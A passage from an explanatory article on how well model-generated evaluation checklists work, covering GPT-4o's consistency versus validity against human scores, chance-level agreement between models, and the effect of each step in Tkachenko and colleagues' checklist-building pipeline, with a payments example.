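| News summaries | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Biomedical summaries | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.30 |

On the biomedical summaries, GPT-4o's scores were fairly consistent with each other but hardly agreed with people's scores. Inconsistent human scores could explain some of that gap, but measurement theory would lead us to expect this pattern. Under the usual assumptions, a measure's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability. If we take 0.73 as the reliability, the limit is 0.85. This is only an upper limit, so a consistent measure can still have low validity.

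Comparing different models was more informative. When several models scored the biomedical summaries with the same model-written criteria, their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was between −0.12 and 0.13, about what chance would produce. For casual dialogue, it was between 0.33 and 0.59. Siro and colleagues suggest that each model has its own "evaluation dialect". A company could treat disagreement between models as a warning of possible errors in the checklist.

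GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may match people's scores better, but the distinction between consistency and validity applies to them too. It also applies to the simulated panel, because its five members are the same model with different profiles. As with capture-recapture, if five checklists from one model all omit the backup, that is only weak evidence that the backup is unnecessary.

### Looking for gaps in the instruction and in trial outputs

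The most direct way to find omissions is to split the instruction into separate requirements and look for each one on the checklist. In Tkachenko and colleagues' pipeline, a model does this and marks each requirement as covered, partially covered or uncovered. In the payments example, this check would find the missing backup and the two partially covered requirements about testing without an engineer's help. It wouldn't find R6, because the instruction doesn't mention it.

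The pipeline starts with five drafts, keeps one, and improves it in several steps. The table shows the effect of each step on four benchmarks. The correlation is between the ranking of outputs under the generated checklists and their ranking under the experts' checklists, which the pipeline has no access to.

| After this step | Average number of items | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of five drafts | 20.6 | 0.364 |
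| Adding items from the other drafts | 23.9 | 0.362 |
| Checking against the instruction | 24.6 | 0.362 |
| Adding items based on deliberately bad outputs | 28.3 | 0.388 |
| Adding items based on outputs meant to be complete | 31.0 | 0.395 |
| Removing misleading items | 26.7 | 0.408 |

Checking against the instruction added fewer than one item per list and left the correlation unchanged. The drafts were already long and came from a capable model, GPT-5.1, so they probably omitted few of the stated requirements. The check may matter more for shorter lists. It could also add an important requirement without affecting the ranking, if every tested output met it.

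The two steps that use trial outputs helped more. The reviewer that looks for faults in each output isn't given the checklist, so its review can't depend on the list being complete. Another call to the model turns any fault the list doesn't cover into a new item. Tkachenko and colleagues didn't test each step on its own, so the order of the steps may account for some of the difference.

A second round of the same steps raised the correlation to 0.428, but the two rankings still differed greatly. On two of the four benchmarks, the pipeline also had material from experts, such as their step-by-step reasoning, so these results are better than the instruction alone would produce.

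The last step removes an item if a weak model's outputs pass it at a rate more than 10 percentage points higher than a strong model's. This can catch items that reward the wrong thing, but the comparison uses only five strong outputs and three weak ones. Suppose the checklist does include the backup, and one of the five strong agents skips it while all three weak agents make one. The pass rates are 80% and 100%, so the pipeline would delete the item because of one strong agent's omission. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the finished checklist. Those experts should also see the deleted items, because restoring a requirement takes much less effort than thinking of it from scratch.
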